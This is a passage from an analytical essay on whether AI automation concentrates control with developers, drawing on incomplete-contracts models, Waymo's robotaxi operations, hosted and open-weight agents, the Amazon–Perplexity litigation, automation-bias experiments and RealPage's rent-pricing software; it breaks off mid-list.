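The first premise, that knowledge gives workers a say, is true of workers who are hard to replace. An accounts clerk may know which suppliers send duplicate invoices, but has little leverage if a newcomer could learn this in a month. Workers can also gain a say without special knowledge, as Hollywood's screenwriters did by striking. Brynjolfsson anticipates part of this objection by limiting his argument to indispensable knowledge.

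His supporters can add that a firm able to replace any one clerk may still need a clerk. Whoever holds the job decides how to handle a smudged invoice or a disputed delivery, because the finance director doesn't have time to look. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the clerk has real authority over such cases without the formal right to decide them. An automated system removes that discretion, even if the clerk never had any influence over company policy. The premise therefore holds better for everyday decisions, which are the kind most deployed systems make, than for large ones.

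### Owning something that others can copy

Automation does not always capture what workers know. A fraud-detection system can find patterns that no investigator has noticed, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call machine-native knowledge. The investigators' knowledge then remains in their heads but becomes less useful. A supporter of the argument can accept this and reword the second premise to say that automation either copies workers' knowledge or makes it unnecessary, since either way the employer no longer has to consult them.

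Copying is more of a problem for the argument, because knowledge that is easy to copy could also flow away from headquarters, as Goldfarb points out in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on an earlier version of the café model. A restaurant chain's head office knows a lot about marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already covers many of its restaurants' routine decisions. If AI gave an independent restaurant owner the same skill at forecasting demand and managing stock, the owner might not need the chain. Goldfarb also cites an experiment in which individuals using AI did as well on an innovation task as teams without it.

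Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen, but argue that central control will still be attractive where decisions depend heavily on one another, which in the model means a high λ and a low α. A chain that buys flour for a thousand restaurants can get terms that a well-advised single owner cannot. But that advantage comes from buying together, and independent owners can sometimes get it through a cooperative or an online platform. Goldfarb's examples are Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, which give small sellers tools for payments, logistics and analysis but leave the business decisions to them. Amazon still sets the rules of its marketplace, so its sellers depend on a larger company even though they have no head office.

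The third premise, that ownership brings residual control, follows from the theory of incomplete contracts as long as an owner can exclude others. In the café model every asset has exactly one owner, which is realistic for an oven, but several people can use copies of a file at once. If headquarters and the manager both had a full copy of the manager's knowledge, control would depend on who owned the oven. Likewise, if every lender could download the same credit model, it would give none of them power over the others, and lenders with something scarce, such as money to lend or loyal customers, would have the advantage.

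Supporters can rightly answer that a company can sell the use of knowledge without giving anyone a copy. SCHUFA gave its partner banks scores but kept its method secret, and customers of a hosted model receive answers but not the trained parameters. In both cases the knowledge is easy for its owner to reproduce and hard for anyone else to obtain. The premise therefore holds for knowledge that its owner can keep secret, whether customers use it to replace workers or to assist them.

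### From headquarters to the developer

In the café model, knowledge passes from a café manager to headquarters, which is the deployer. The model does not include an outside company that supplies the software. Mrs. Fields developed its own system, so it was both developer and deployer. The model and its evidence are therefore about store managers losing decisions to their employer. The fourth premise, that the owner is the developer, needs separate support.

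That support could come from a market with few suppliers, from hosting, or from developers learning from their customers' data. With few suppliers, a deployer that dislikes how a model behaves has no better alternative. Goldfarb argues that competing models, and rules that permit open ones, would limit developers' ability to centralise power through their platforms. But a monopolist that sold copies of its model outright could charge high prices and still be unable to alter the copies afterwards.

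Hosting fills that gap, and is the most direct way for a developer to gain control from the knowledge in a machine. But it gives the developer just as much control over an assistant that replaces nobody, so it doesn't by itself link developer control to automation.

The original argument about knowledge applies most closely when a developer learns from its customers' data. Suppose a developer processes loan applications for fifty banks, and its contracts let it train its model on those applications and on records of which borrowers later defaulted. The developer could end up knowing more about lending than any of the banks, and a bank that left would lose the benefit of the other forty-nine banks' experience. If the contracts forbid such training, each bank's experience stays with that bank, even if it no longer has loan officers to use it.

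The café model can also show how automation might matter here, though Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not use it this way. In this version, the developer replaces headquarters and two lenders replace the managers. The lenders compete, so they may gain little from coordination, except where pooled data makes predictions much better. While each lender still has experienced loan officers, it could manage fairly well alone. If α is 0.8, the threshold for central control is 3.4. If both lenders then automate and dismiss their loan officers, and α falls to 0.1, the threshold drops to 1.3. Even a modest benefit from pooling data would then favour letting the developer decide.

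This is probably the best defence of the claim that automation increases developers' control. A deployer that gives up its own expertise becomes less able to manage without its supplier. An assistive system that keeps loan officers practised at assessing loans would preserve more of that ability. But α falls only if the lender has no other way to assess loans. A lender with its own copy of the model, or access to a comparable one from a competing supplier, could keep α high without employing any loan officers. The threshold also indicates only which arrangement would produce more, and lenders or regulators may refuse to hand over decisions even where doing so would be efficient.

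### An engineering elite

*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) argues that the leading AI companies' pursuit of autonomous, human-like intelligence tends to place decisions in the hands of an "engineering elite". The seven scholars who wrote it include the political theorist Danielle Allen, and several worked for Microsoft. Their argument starts from how these companies measure success. If they judge a system by how well it works without human help, its builders have reason to put as many resources as possible into the machine and to involve as few people as possible.

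Their example is GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. By their account, Microsoft invested $1 billion in its development in a single year through OpenAI, which had about 150 employees. That is nearly $7 million per employee, roughly the ratio of Soviet investment in 1975 to the staff of Gosplan, the state planning agency. The comparison shows how few people directed a very large investment. It is less informative about deployed systems, because a company that decides what to build does not necessarily control every later use. For example, an equally small team could build a model that others can download.

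Siddarth and colleagues also disagree with Brynjolfsson and Hitzig about whether central control works. They consider it partly an illusion and note that Soviet planners left many decisions to people on the ground because they could not see or act on all the details. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI might remove this obstacle. If it does, decisions will move to the centre because central control has become more efficient. If it doesn't, companies may still centralise decisions, but their systems will decide badly whenever local circumstances matter, and staff will work around those systems.

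As an alternative, Siddarth and colleagues favour technology that complements people, invites wide participation and develops in many places at once. They mention Copilot, a programming assistant based on OpenAI's technology, as a partial departure from the ideal of autonomy. Copilot does not replace the programmer, but it came from the same small group of companies. They acknowledge this and doubt that such departures can overcome the centralising tendency they criticise. Their example therefore suggests that replacing autonomous systems with ones that assist people would not be enough to disperse developers' power.

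### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) extends the argument from companies to whole societies. It starts with rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil. Because these states depend less on taxing productive workers, they have less reason to build schools, roads and fair courts, and many resource-rich countries have remained poor. Drago and Laine expect advanced AI to have a similar effect, because governments and companies will lose their incentive to invest in people once machines produce most income.

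Drago and Laine give developers a prominent role, predicting that AI companies will become "the new rentiers" and collect payments from every industry that uses their systems to replace workers. But they also expect control to lie with the states where those companies are based and with the firms that supply chips, robots, raw materials and electricity. They don't show which of these groups would prevail. Their prediction is about a future technology. In an earlier post, also titled *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago assumed that the effect would begin once AI that outperformed humans at most economic activity was widely available.

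The analogy with oil is disputed. According to *Debunking the 'curse of oil'* (2008), the economists Michael Alexeev and Robert Conrad found that oil and mineral wealth neither improved nor worsened a country's institutions. Drago and Laine cite later research in which most states became less democratic after discovering oil, though those already strongly democratic did not. They discuss Norway, which saved its oil income in a public fund, and Oman, where child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, but its infant mortality was 109 per thousand in 2010.

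These contrasts suggest that institutions and political pressure matter at least as much as the source of a government's income. Drago and Laine partly agree, but they expect AI to weaken political pressure. They follow other scholars in attributing the Gulf monarchies' welfare spending to the threat of revolt. They argue that a government with AI surveillance and autonomous drones would have less to fear from its people.

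*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) compares this idea with the more optimistic view that AI will resemble earlier waves of automation, which destroyed some jobs but created new jobs and industries. Drago and Laine answer that a laptop needed an analyst to operate it, whereas a sufficiently capable AI system could do the analyst's job by itself. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing the units of text that AI models process, accepts Drago and Laine's analogy and urges governments to introduce the tax while they still have an incentive to do so. But it exaggerates the evidence by listing Oman among states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

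Drago and Laine's most useful historical example for the question of control is bronze weapons. Drawing on research by McInnes and colleagues, they describe how these weapons concentrated power in ancient societies, because bronze was scarce and only a small elite of warriors could have it. Iron later allowed rulers to arm a large part of the population, and power became less concentrated. Both metals augmented fighters rather than replacing them, but many more people could get iron. If access matters in the same way for AI, the number of suppliers and the availability of open-weight models will affect the concentration of power even when every system assists a human.

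To address this concern, they want AI that augments people in the short term, but in the long term they want systems that answer to individual users, so that everyone has some control in an economy run largely by AI. Their website, The Intelligence Curse, adds that better institutions alone would not be stable, because economic incentives would keep undermining them.

### What assistive tools learn

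The fifth premise, that augmentation leaves knowledge with workers, fails when an assistive tool also records what they know. The call-centre assistant replaced no workers, but it gave beginners part of the best agents' skill through software that those agents did not own. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite the study of that assistant as evidence that AI makes tacit knowledge transferable, alongside systems that learn from eye-tracking and from data collected by vehicles.

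An assistive system can capture more of workers' knowledge than one that replaces them at once. A system that takes over loan applications on its first day collects no further human decisions, while one that advises loan officers can record for years when they accept its advice, when they reject it and how the loans turn out. If the bank keeps these records, its head office learns from its staff. If the records also go to a developer that is allowed to train on them, the developer learns from the staff of every bank it serves. It could eventually learn enough to offer a version that needs no loan officers.

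Workers may also learn less when good advice is always available. In the theoretical model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), sufficiently accurate AI recommendations can lead people to put so little effort into learning that society's general knowledge eventually disappears, even though each person receives excellent personal advice. Beyond some point, greater accuracy can leave people worse off. The collapse depends on people cutting their effort sharply when AI does the work for them, and better ways of sharing what people learn make it less likely. The paper also acknowledges evidence that AI can complement human learning, for example by helping scientists design proteins.

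Defenders of the premise can reply that a company can give workers a tool without recording how they use it. An electric cable stripper makes electricians faster without capturing what they know about wiring, and a company could run an AI assistant locally and delete its records. Workers also learn from good tools, as the call-centre agents did from their assistant. And a loan officer can refuse to sign a bad loan as long as she has her job, even if she has shared everything she knows with a machine.

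These replies are strongest for tools that create new work. The first technicians to maintain spacecraft, for example, would learn things that no archive contained. Neither their employer nor a developer could train a system to replace them until somebody had recorded enough of their repairs.

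## Automated systems with and without developer control

Companies have recorded far more driving than spacecraft repair. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 171 million miles by the end of 2025, according to *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* (Oh, 2026). Its cars carry paying passengers without a human driver.

Waymo's system probably fits the claim about automation better than any other now in use. The company has replaced the taxi driver, and it holds all five powers a developer can have after deployment: to set defaults, change them by update, limit use, withdraw access and observe what happens. Other systems automate work just as completely, but their developers have only some of these powers, or almost none.

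### A taxi service run by its developer

At the end of October 2026, Waymo operated in 15 American cities and listed 15 more as next, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). A spokesperson said in mid-November that Waymo was handling more than half a million trips a week, as cited in FutureSearch's *Waymo weekly paid rides Q4 2026* (2026). That is about ten times as many as in May 2024.

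A Waymo passenger chooses the destination, but Waymo's training and settings determine nearly everything else, including the route, how long the car waits for a gap in traffic and where it pulls over. Waymo is both developer and deployer because it runs the cars as well as the software, so it can change how they drive without persuading another company to accept the change. A taxi firm would have to retrain each of its human drivers, and some would ignore the new instructions.

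Waymo also decides where the cars go, within limits set by regulators. In October, it announced almost 250 square miles of new service area across five places within a week, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*. In California, it first needed permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission, which in August approved an expansion covering 18 counties.

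The company can withdraw the service just as widely. In spring 2026 it stopped using freeways for more than two months, resuming at the end of July. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates that weekly rides in California fell from about 330,000 in April to 288,000 in July and August, then rose to 357,000 in September. The dip coincides with the pause, though the data cannot prove that the pause caused it. Passengers who wanted to take the freeway could still call a human driver, whereas a bank that has dismissed its loan officers has a weaker fallback.

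Waymo can also monitor its system in operation, partly because the cars request remote assistance. In California they stopped for it 161,824 times between July and September, about four times for every 100 rides. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had around 70 remote agents on duty at any time in February for 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 cars. About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines, Axios reported in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

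Waymo's fleet response agents advise the driving system, which takes the final step, reversing the usual arrangement between a person and an AI assistant. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told Congress that the driving system keeps final authority over all decisions, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo's Fully Autonomous Vehicles Have Fleet Response Agents in the Philippines* (2026). Only an American team that handles crashes and other incidents could move a stopped vehicle remotely (The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026).

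A machine, like a bank clerk, can have this kind of formal authority without real authority. Every robotaxi company told Senator Ed Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office (2026) cites a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car that casts doubt on this. If a car follows bad advice, the remote agent has real authority at that moment. Whether the car or the agent prevails makes little difference to developer control, since Waymo organises both the software and the people who advise it.

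Waymo's control depends on its choice to run a taxi service as well as on the absence of a driver. eWeek's *Waymo Accelerates* describes a strategy centred on robotaxis rather than on licensing the technology to carmakers. If Waymo instead sold its system outright to local taxi firms, they could choose their own service areas and refuse updates. The cars would still have no drivers, but Waymo would lose most of its control over where they went and how they drove.

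Running its own ride service is expensive for Waymo. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and several smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, and Waymo has raised money from outside investors and lenders to expand. A company under more financial pressure might prefer to sell licences and let others buy the cars.

Developer and deployer are closer to being separate in Austin and Atlanta, where passengers reach Waymo's cars through Uber. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 300 cars in Austin and more than 200 in Atlanta. Uber deals with the passengers there and could presumably send them a human driver instead, but this gives it no control over how Waymo's software drives.

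### A hosted agent in somebody else's business

Unlike Waymo and Uber, most businesses that automate work with AI give the system its instructions but rent the model. For example, an online shop might use a hosted agent to deal with complaints about damaged goods. Customers send photographs, and the agent decides whether to give a refund. No employee sees the ordinary cases.

The shop writes its refund policy into the agent's instructions. It also sets the agent's permissions, which might allow it to look up an order and issue a refund but not change a customer's address. Finally, it sets a threshold, say €50, above which a complaint goes to a person.

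The developer influences the decisions that these choices leave open. The policy might promise refunds for "damaged" goods without specifying whether a dented box counts, in which case the model's training largely determines the answer. If 8,000 complaints a month fall below the threshold and the agent accepts 80% of them, it issues 6,400 refunds. A new version of the model that was slightly more lenient about dents might accept 85%. The shop would then pay for 400 more refunds a month, or €12,000 if the average refund is €30, without having changed its policy.

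The shop can delay such a change by choosing a dated version of the model, but only until the developer retires that version. It must also follow the developer's usage policies, which probably restrict a shop that gives refunds less than a bank that wants to approve loans automatically. If the developer closes the account, the agent stops and complaints pile up until the shop finds another supplier or enough staff. The developer may also be able to read the exchanges, depending on the contract.

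The shop's control depends largely on where it enforces its limits. If the €50 threshold is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, it works only as long as the model follows it, and an update could make the model less reliable at doing so. If the shop's own payment software rejects any larger refund, no change to the model can get a €60 refund through. The developer can still influence which smaller refunds customers receive, but no single mistaken refund can cost the shop more than €50.

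Agents that write software give the deployer a more durable result. A firm can let an agent work on one part of its code, run automatic tests and accept whatever passes. The developer influences how the agent solves each problem, including details the tests don't cover. But if the developer later withdraws access, the finished code keeps running, and the firm's own programmers can read and change it. Windsurf, by contrast, had trouble when Anthropic cut its direct access to Claude because its product depended on new answers from the model every day. A shop that needs a new decision from a model on every complaint is in much the same position.

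These agents are some evidence for the claim. Because no employee reads each complaint, a change in the model reaches the customer directly, as supporters predict. But the size of the effect depends on instructions, permissions and thresholds, which the deployer can tighten without bringing employees back to do the work.

### Models on the firm's own machines

The shop could remove most of the developer's remaining powers by running an open-weight model on its own computers, as in the invoice example. It could also change the model's defaults by training it further on, say, 5,000 old complaints and the decisions its staff had made about them. The model would then handle complaints about dented boxes more as the shop's employees used to.

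Such training rarely removes all of the original developer's influence. If none of the 5,000 complaints involved a product that arrived undamaged but smelled of smoke, the model's answer to such a complaint would still depend a good deal on its earlier training. However, the developer chose that training before release and can't adjust it in response to anything the shop does.

Licences vary in how much they restrict. Alibaba released the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the model in the invoice system, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is irrevocable and allows commercial use and modification. Meta sets more conditions for its Llama models, including that companies with more than 700 million monthly users ask for a separate licence. That condition would not affect an ordinary shop, and Meta would struggle to enforce a stricter one on a local copy.

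Open-weight models are common enough for this to matter. They accounted for about a third of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2025, but that share is a poor guide to how many decisions deployers make on their own machines, because OpenRouter's traffic goes to other companies' servers. Requests that firms send to models on their own machines are hard to count because researchers can't see them, and this privacy is what makes local models attractive to firms.

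The best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by months rather than years. How much this gap matters to a deployer depends on the task. Matching invoices is the same job every month, so a firm whose model already does it well loses little by waiting for a better one. But even a few months' lag might hurt a software company whose competitors use the newest hosted models to write complex programs.

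This gives the makers of open-weight models some influence, but only over which model a firm adopts next. A firm can keep using its present copy for as long as it has suitable hardware, but it can't make Alibaba publish a better one. If Alibaba offered its future models only as a hosted service, firms that wanted the improvements would have to accept Alibaba's control or switch to another maker of open-weight models.

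### The factory robot

Industrial robots are an older counterexample to the claim. A typical welding robot repeats a program that sets where it moves, in what order and how fast. The factory's engineers, or a contractor they hired, wrote that program for one product. The robot's manufacturer supplies the arm and the software that turns the program into motion, but usually has no part in deciding what the factory welds.

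The manufacturer sets some defaults, such as maximum speeds and the conditions for an emergency stop. It may offer updates, which the factory can often postpone or decline. The weight an arm can carry limits its uses, and the warranty may too. A manufacturer cannot normally halt a robot that has no outside connection, but it can make the robot harder to keep running by withholding spare parts or repair software. The FTC accused John Deere of doing something similar with tractors. Unless the factory shares its data, the manufacturer will not know how many welds the robot makes each day.

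Much of the evidence on automation concerns robots. If the robots in the Dutch and German studies resembled this one, their makers gained hardly any control over the factories' decisions, even if the factories gained control over their workers.

A robot's movements could instead come from a hosted model that interprets camera images as the robot works. The model's developer could then change how the robot handles every part on the line. The welders would have lost their jobs with either design.

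### Amazon against Perplexity

So far, the developer and the deployer have divided control between them. When an agent acts on another company's website, that company can also stop it.

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with a built-in agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon for its user. Comet runs on the user's computer, but when the user asks for a product, the Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on how to navigate. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes this process, drawing on the court's opinion. The agent takes over a shopper's task rather than an employee's, but it raises the same question of who controls its choices.

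Perplexity has most of the powers of the developer of a hosted system. It determines how the Assistant searches when the user is vague, and it can change this by altering what its servers send back. It can refuse some kinds of task or stop offering the service, and it receives screenshots of the pages its customers view. But every purchase also depends on Amazon, which designs the pages and can try to keep the Assistant out.

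Amazon sued Perplexity, and in March 2026 a district court issued a preliminary injunction that temporarily barred the Assistant from operating inside Amazon accounts. On appeal, Amazon called Comet's conduct "a textbook violation" of federal and state law, while Perplexity argued that the ban was meant to stifle rivals (Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, 2026).

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, threw out the injunction on 4 August. The main federal hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the judges took this word to mean a person and treated the Assistant, "however advanced", as a tool. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. It was therefore the user who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's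 help, and Amazon was unlikely to win under the hacking law. Its claim under a similar Californian statute failed for the same reason. The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

The ruling covers who accessed a computer, which is a narrower question than who controlled the shopping. A user who asks for "a good kettle" and accepts whatever arrives has accessed Amazon in the court's sense, even though Perplexity's software may have chosen the kettle. In the German credit case, European judges looked beyond the bank's formal decision to the company that had calculated the score. The American judges had no reason to do anything similar, because the statute before them concerned access. They also declined to decide whether the Assistant was more like a browser that fills in an address,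 as Perplexity suggested, or did much more than that, as Amazon argued.

The appeals court's August ruling decided only the injunction, not the whole lawsuit. The court left that ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

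Amazon can also block agents without going to court. In the same week, it began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Shoppers who had sent Muse to the site saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions the shoppers had agreed to. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself, appears to store customers' login details and bypasses the personalised parts of Amazon's pages. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent cannot see passwords or payment methods.

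Some of these objections are about security, and others are about Amazon's business. A shop that earns money by choosing what customers see first has a reason to object to an agent that ignores that placement, even if the agent is safe. An outsider cannot easily tell which motive is behind a particular block.

### Who should control the agent's access

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, use the theory of incomplete contracts to analyse this kind of dispute. When a customer has the right to search and buy by hand, her contract often leaves open whether she may have software do so for her. Zhang and Xu call the authority to choose this a delegation right. It is revocable, and she remains the account holder. It covers only how she does what she could already do, and gives neither her nor the software any claim to the platform's servers or data.

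Their model has a user, a company that provides the agent, and a platform. Each can make investments that pay off only if the three work together. The user might set up preferences and checks, the agent company might adapt its software to the platform, and the platform might improve its fraud detection. The three then divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, the rule that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig applied to the cafés. Each share depends on what two parties could achieve if the third refused to cooperate.

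Suppose, using invented numbers, that automated shopping is worth 90 if the user, the agent company and Amazon all cooperate. Under platform control, Amazon can veto the agent, so it is as indispensable as the other two, and each receives 30. If adapting the agent to the site costs 32, the agent company won't do it, and nobody gets anything.

Under user control, the platform has no veto. Suppose the user and the agent company could still obtain 60 without the platform's active help. The platform then adds 30 if it joins last, which happens in a third of the possible orders, and nothing otherwise. Its share falls to 10, and the other two receive 40 each. The agent company now gains 8 by making the investment.

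But the agent might overload the site or expose other people's data, and the company that built it would not bear all of that harm. If the harm to others comes to 20 and the company could prevent it by spending 5, it has no reason to spend the money under user control.

Zhang and Xu propose certified delegation as a remedy. The platform may not refuse an agent merely because it is automated, provided the agent meets verifiable requirements. These include clear authorisation from the user, a way to revoke it, records for auditors, and limits on traffic and data collection. The platform regains control over an agent that fails to meet them. In the example, the agent company pays the extra 5 because certification raises its share from 30 to 40.

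| Who controls access | Agent company's share | Its costs | Does it invest? | Total gain after costs and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | 30 | 32 | No | 0 |
| User | 40 | 32 | Yes | 38 |
| User, if the agent is certified | 40 | 37 | Yes | 53 |

If certification cost more than 8, the agent company would stay out and the total would be zero again. A platform that could write the certification requirements might therefore regain its veto by making them expensive to meet. Whoever sets the standard gains some control, and that might be a regulator or an industry body that neither built nor uses the agent.

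The model is about which arrangement would work best, and its simulations are illustrations rather than estimates of what happened between Amazon and Perplexity. But it covers a kind of control that a comparison of developers and deployers would miss. When customers shopped by hand, Amazon could influence what they saw but didn't have to decide whether they could use an agent. Automation made that decision necessary, and under platform control Amazon makes it. The agent's developer could therefore have all five powers over its own system and still be unable to have it buy anything on Amazon.

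A platform's veto is easier to defend on a messaging service than on a shopping site. Zhang and Xu contrast the Amazon dispute with one between WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, and Doubao, an AI assistant. A shopping agent mostly deals with products and prices, but an agent inside a messaging account also reads messages from friends and colleagues who never agreed to this.

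## Assistive systems in which a human takes the final step

A shopping agent that must ask its user before paying is an assistive system, because the user takes the final step. A user who has compared three kettles and rejects the agent's choice clearly controls the purchase, but when a user taps "approve" without opening the page, the developer's design of the agent determines what they buy.

### What a reviewer needs

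Treating a human signature as human control is well justified when the reviewer can refuse, has relevant information and has time to think. Suppose a loan officer knows that an applicant's employer is about to close. If she can reject the loan without getting into trouble, a developer cannot get the loan approved just by changing the model. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she has real as well as formal authority.

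Each of these conditions can fail while the others hold. In the German credit case, the bank's staff could refuse a loan but had no access to the factors behind the score. An officer may have full information, but if she has to decide 200 applications in an eight-hour day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each. And if she must justify every disagreement with the system to her boss, she may save her objections for the worst cases.

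Few studies examine how organisations divide authority between people and AI. *From Automation to Augmentation* reviewed 120 papers on human-centred workplaces and found only 14 that directly addressed who has the authority to decide.

### Why a firm might leave the decision with a person

A firm can have good reason to keep a person in charge even if its AI system finds the right answer more often. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to an employee who works with an AI system. The AI identifies the firm's best option with probability *E* and otherwise reports nothing. The employee learns about the options with probability *e*, which depends on her effort.

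The two sides disagree somewhat about what is best. The employee's favourite option gives the firm a fraction α of what its own favourite would, and the firm's favourite gives her a fraction β of what hers would. Whoever has authority picks their own favourite if they have found it, and otherwise accepts the other's proposal. If the firm's best option is worth 1, the firm can expect

*eα* + (1 − *e*)*E*

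when the employee has authority, and

*E* + (1 − *E*)*eα*

when the AI has it. The employee's effort differs between the two. With authority, she can act on whatever she learns. Without it, her work matters only when the AI has found nothing, so she does less of it.

Suppose *E* is 0.7, α is 0.9 and β is 0.5. The employee's favourite option is worth 0.8 to her, and effort *e* costs her *e*²/2. She chooses *e* = 0.8 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.52 with authority and *e* = 0.8 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.24 without it. Over 1,000 decisions, the results are as follows.

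| | Employee has authority | AI has authority |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions based on the employee's findings | 520 | 72 |
| Decisions based on the AI's findings | 336 | 700 |
| Neither finds a good option | 144 | 228 |
| Total value to the firm | 804 | 765 |

The AI finds an answer 70% of the time and the employee only 52%, but the firm does better with the employee in charge because she then solves many of the cases the AI fails to solve. With these numbers, the firm should transfer authority to the AI only if *E* exceeds 87.5%. If *E* is below 40%, the firm would do better without any AI, because the employee reduces her effort by more than the AI's help makes up for.

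Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm might choose a less reliable AI than it could have, so that its employee keeps making an effort. It might even choose an "antagonistic" AI, whose recommendations she dislikes so much that she works to find an alternative.

Their model leaves out the developer, but it suggests how a developer's influence could grow without a change in who signs off on decisions. Suppose an update raises *E* from 0.7 to 0.85. The employee keeps her authority but reduces her effort, so *e* falls to 0.46. The AI's findings now determine 459 of the 1,000 decisions instead of 336. The firm is better off, and it may not notice that its employee is making fewer of the decisions.

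In the basic version of the model, an AI that has no answer gives no output. But real systems often present a wrong answer as confidently as a right one, so the reviewer also has to recognise the mistake.

### How often professionals follow wrong advice

Several experiments have tested whether medical professionals recognise when an AI system's suggestions are wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

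*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 American clinicians on written cases of acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians made 73% of diagnoses correctly. Advice from an accurate model raised this by about 3 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased one lowered it by about 11. Some clinicians also saw images highlighting the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on. These explanations made little difference, even though they should have exposed the biased model.

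Training people to use AI may not solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. All of them received advice from ChatGPT on six written cases, but for half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained planted errors. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the rest. The effect also occurs outside medicine. *From Automation to Augmentation* recounts an earlier experiment in which management consultants did 19 percentage points worse with GPT-4 on tasks beyond its abilities.

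In these experiments, changing the advice changed the conclusions of trained people who were free to ignore it. The experiments cannot show how often bad advice causes harm in practice, because all the participants worked on test cases in which no patient or client depended on the answer, and the advice often contained more errors than a good product would make.

The results also give some support to the claim that automation leaves developers with more control. When the system's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists still graded nearly half of the images correctly. If the system had issued its grades without a radiologist, none of those errors would have been corrected.

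### Losing the ability to work without AI

Reviewers may become worse at catching errors after working with AI for a while. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looks for this effect at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The system marks suspicious areas on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. Because the clinics still performed some colonoscopies without it, the researchers could compare unassisted examinations before and after the doctors had worked with AI.

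In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something other than AI could have caused the decline. The clinics performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those assisted by AI, nearly twice as many as before, and busier doctors may have been less thorough. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, although they might quickly get used to waiting for the system to mark something.

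By contrast, the call-centre agents described earlier still worked faster when their assistant failed than they had before they started using it. This may be because the assistant gave them wording and solutions they could remember, whereas an expert learns little from a mark on a screen about where to look next time.

If the Polish result holds up, it weakens the best defence of the claim about automation, which was that a firm that dismisses its experts becomes dependent on its supplier. A clinic could keep all its doctors and still become more dependent, because if the developer withdrew the system, they would miss more adenomas than they did before using it.

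### One pricing method, many landlords

A doctor who misses an adenoma harms one patient, but the effects can be much wider when thousands of reviewers get their recommendations from the same company. RealPage, a Texas software company, recommends rents to landlords across the United States. The federal government and ten states described its methods in a January 2025 amended complaint, which appears in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). The complaint gives one side's allegations, though much of it draws on RealPage's own documents.

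RealPage estimated that it had at least 80% of the market for such software. Landlords used its two main products, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, for about 3 million apartments. RealPage collected confidential data on more than 16 million apartments through these and other products.

Three or four times a year, RealPage trained the models behind AI Revenue Management on millions of leases and applications from competing landlords. It then applied the resulting parameters to every client in the country. Each night the software calculated a rent for every floor plan, meaning a group of similar apartments in one building. It did this in several steps:

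1. It identified comparable properties nearby and used their signed leases to estimate the range of market rents.
2. It forecast how many apartments the building would let and compared this with actual lettings.
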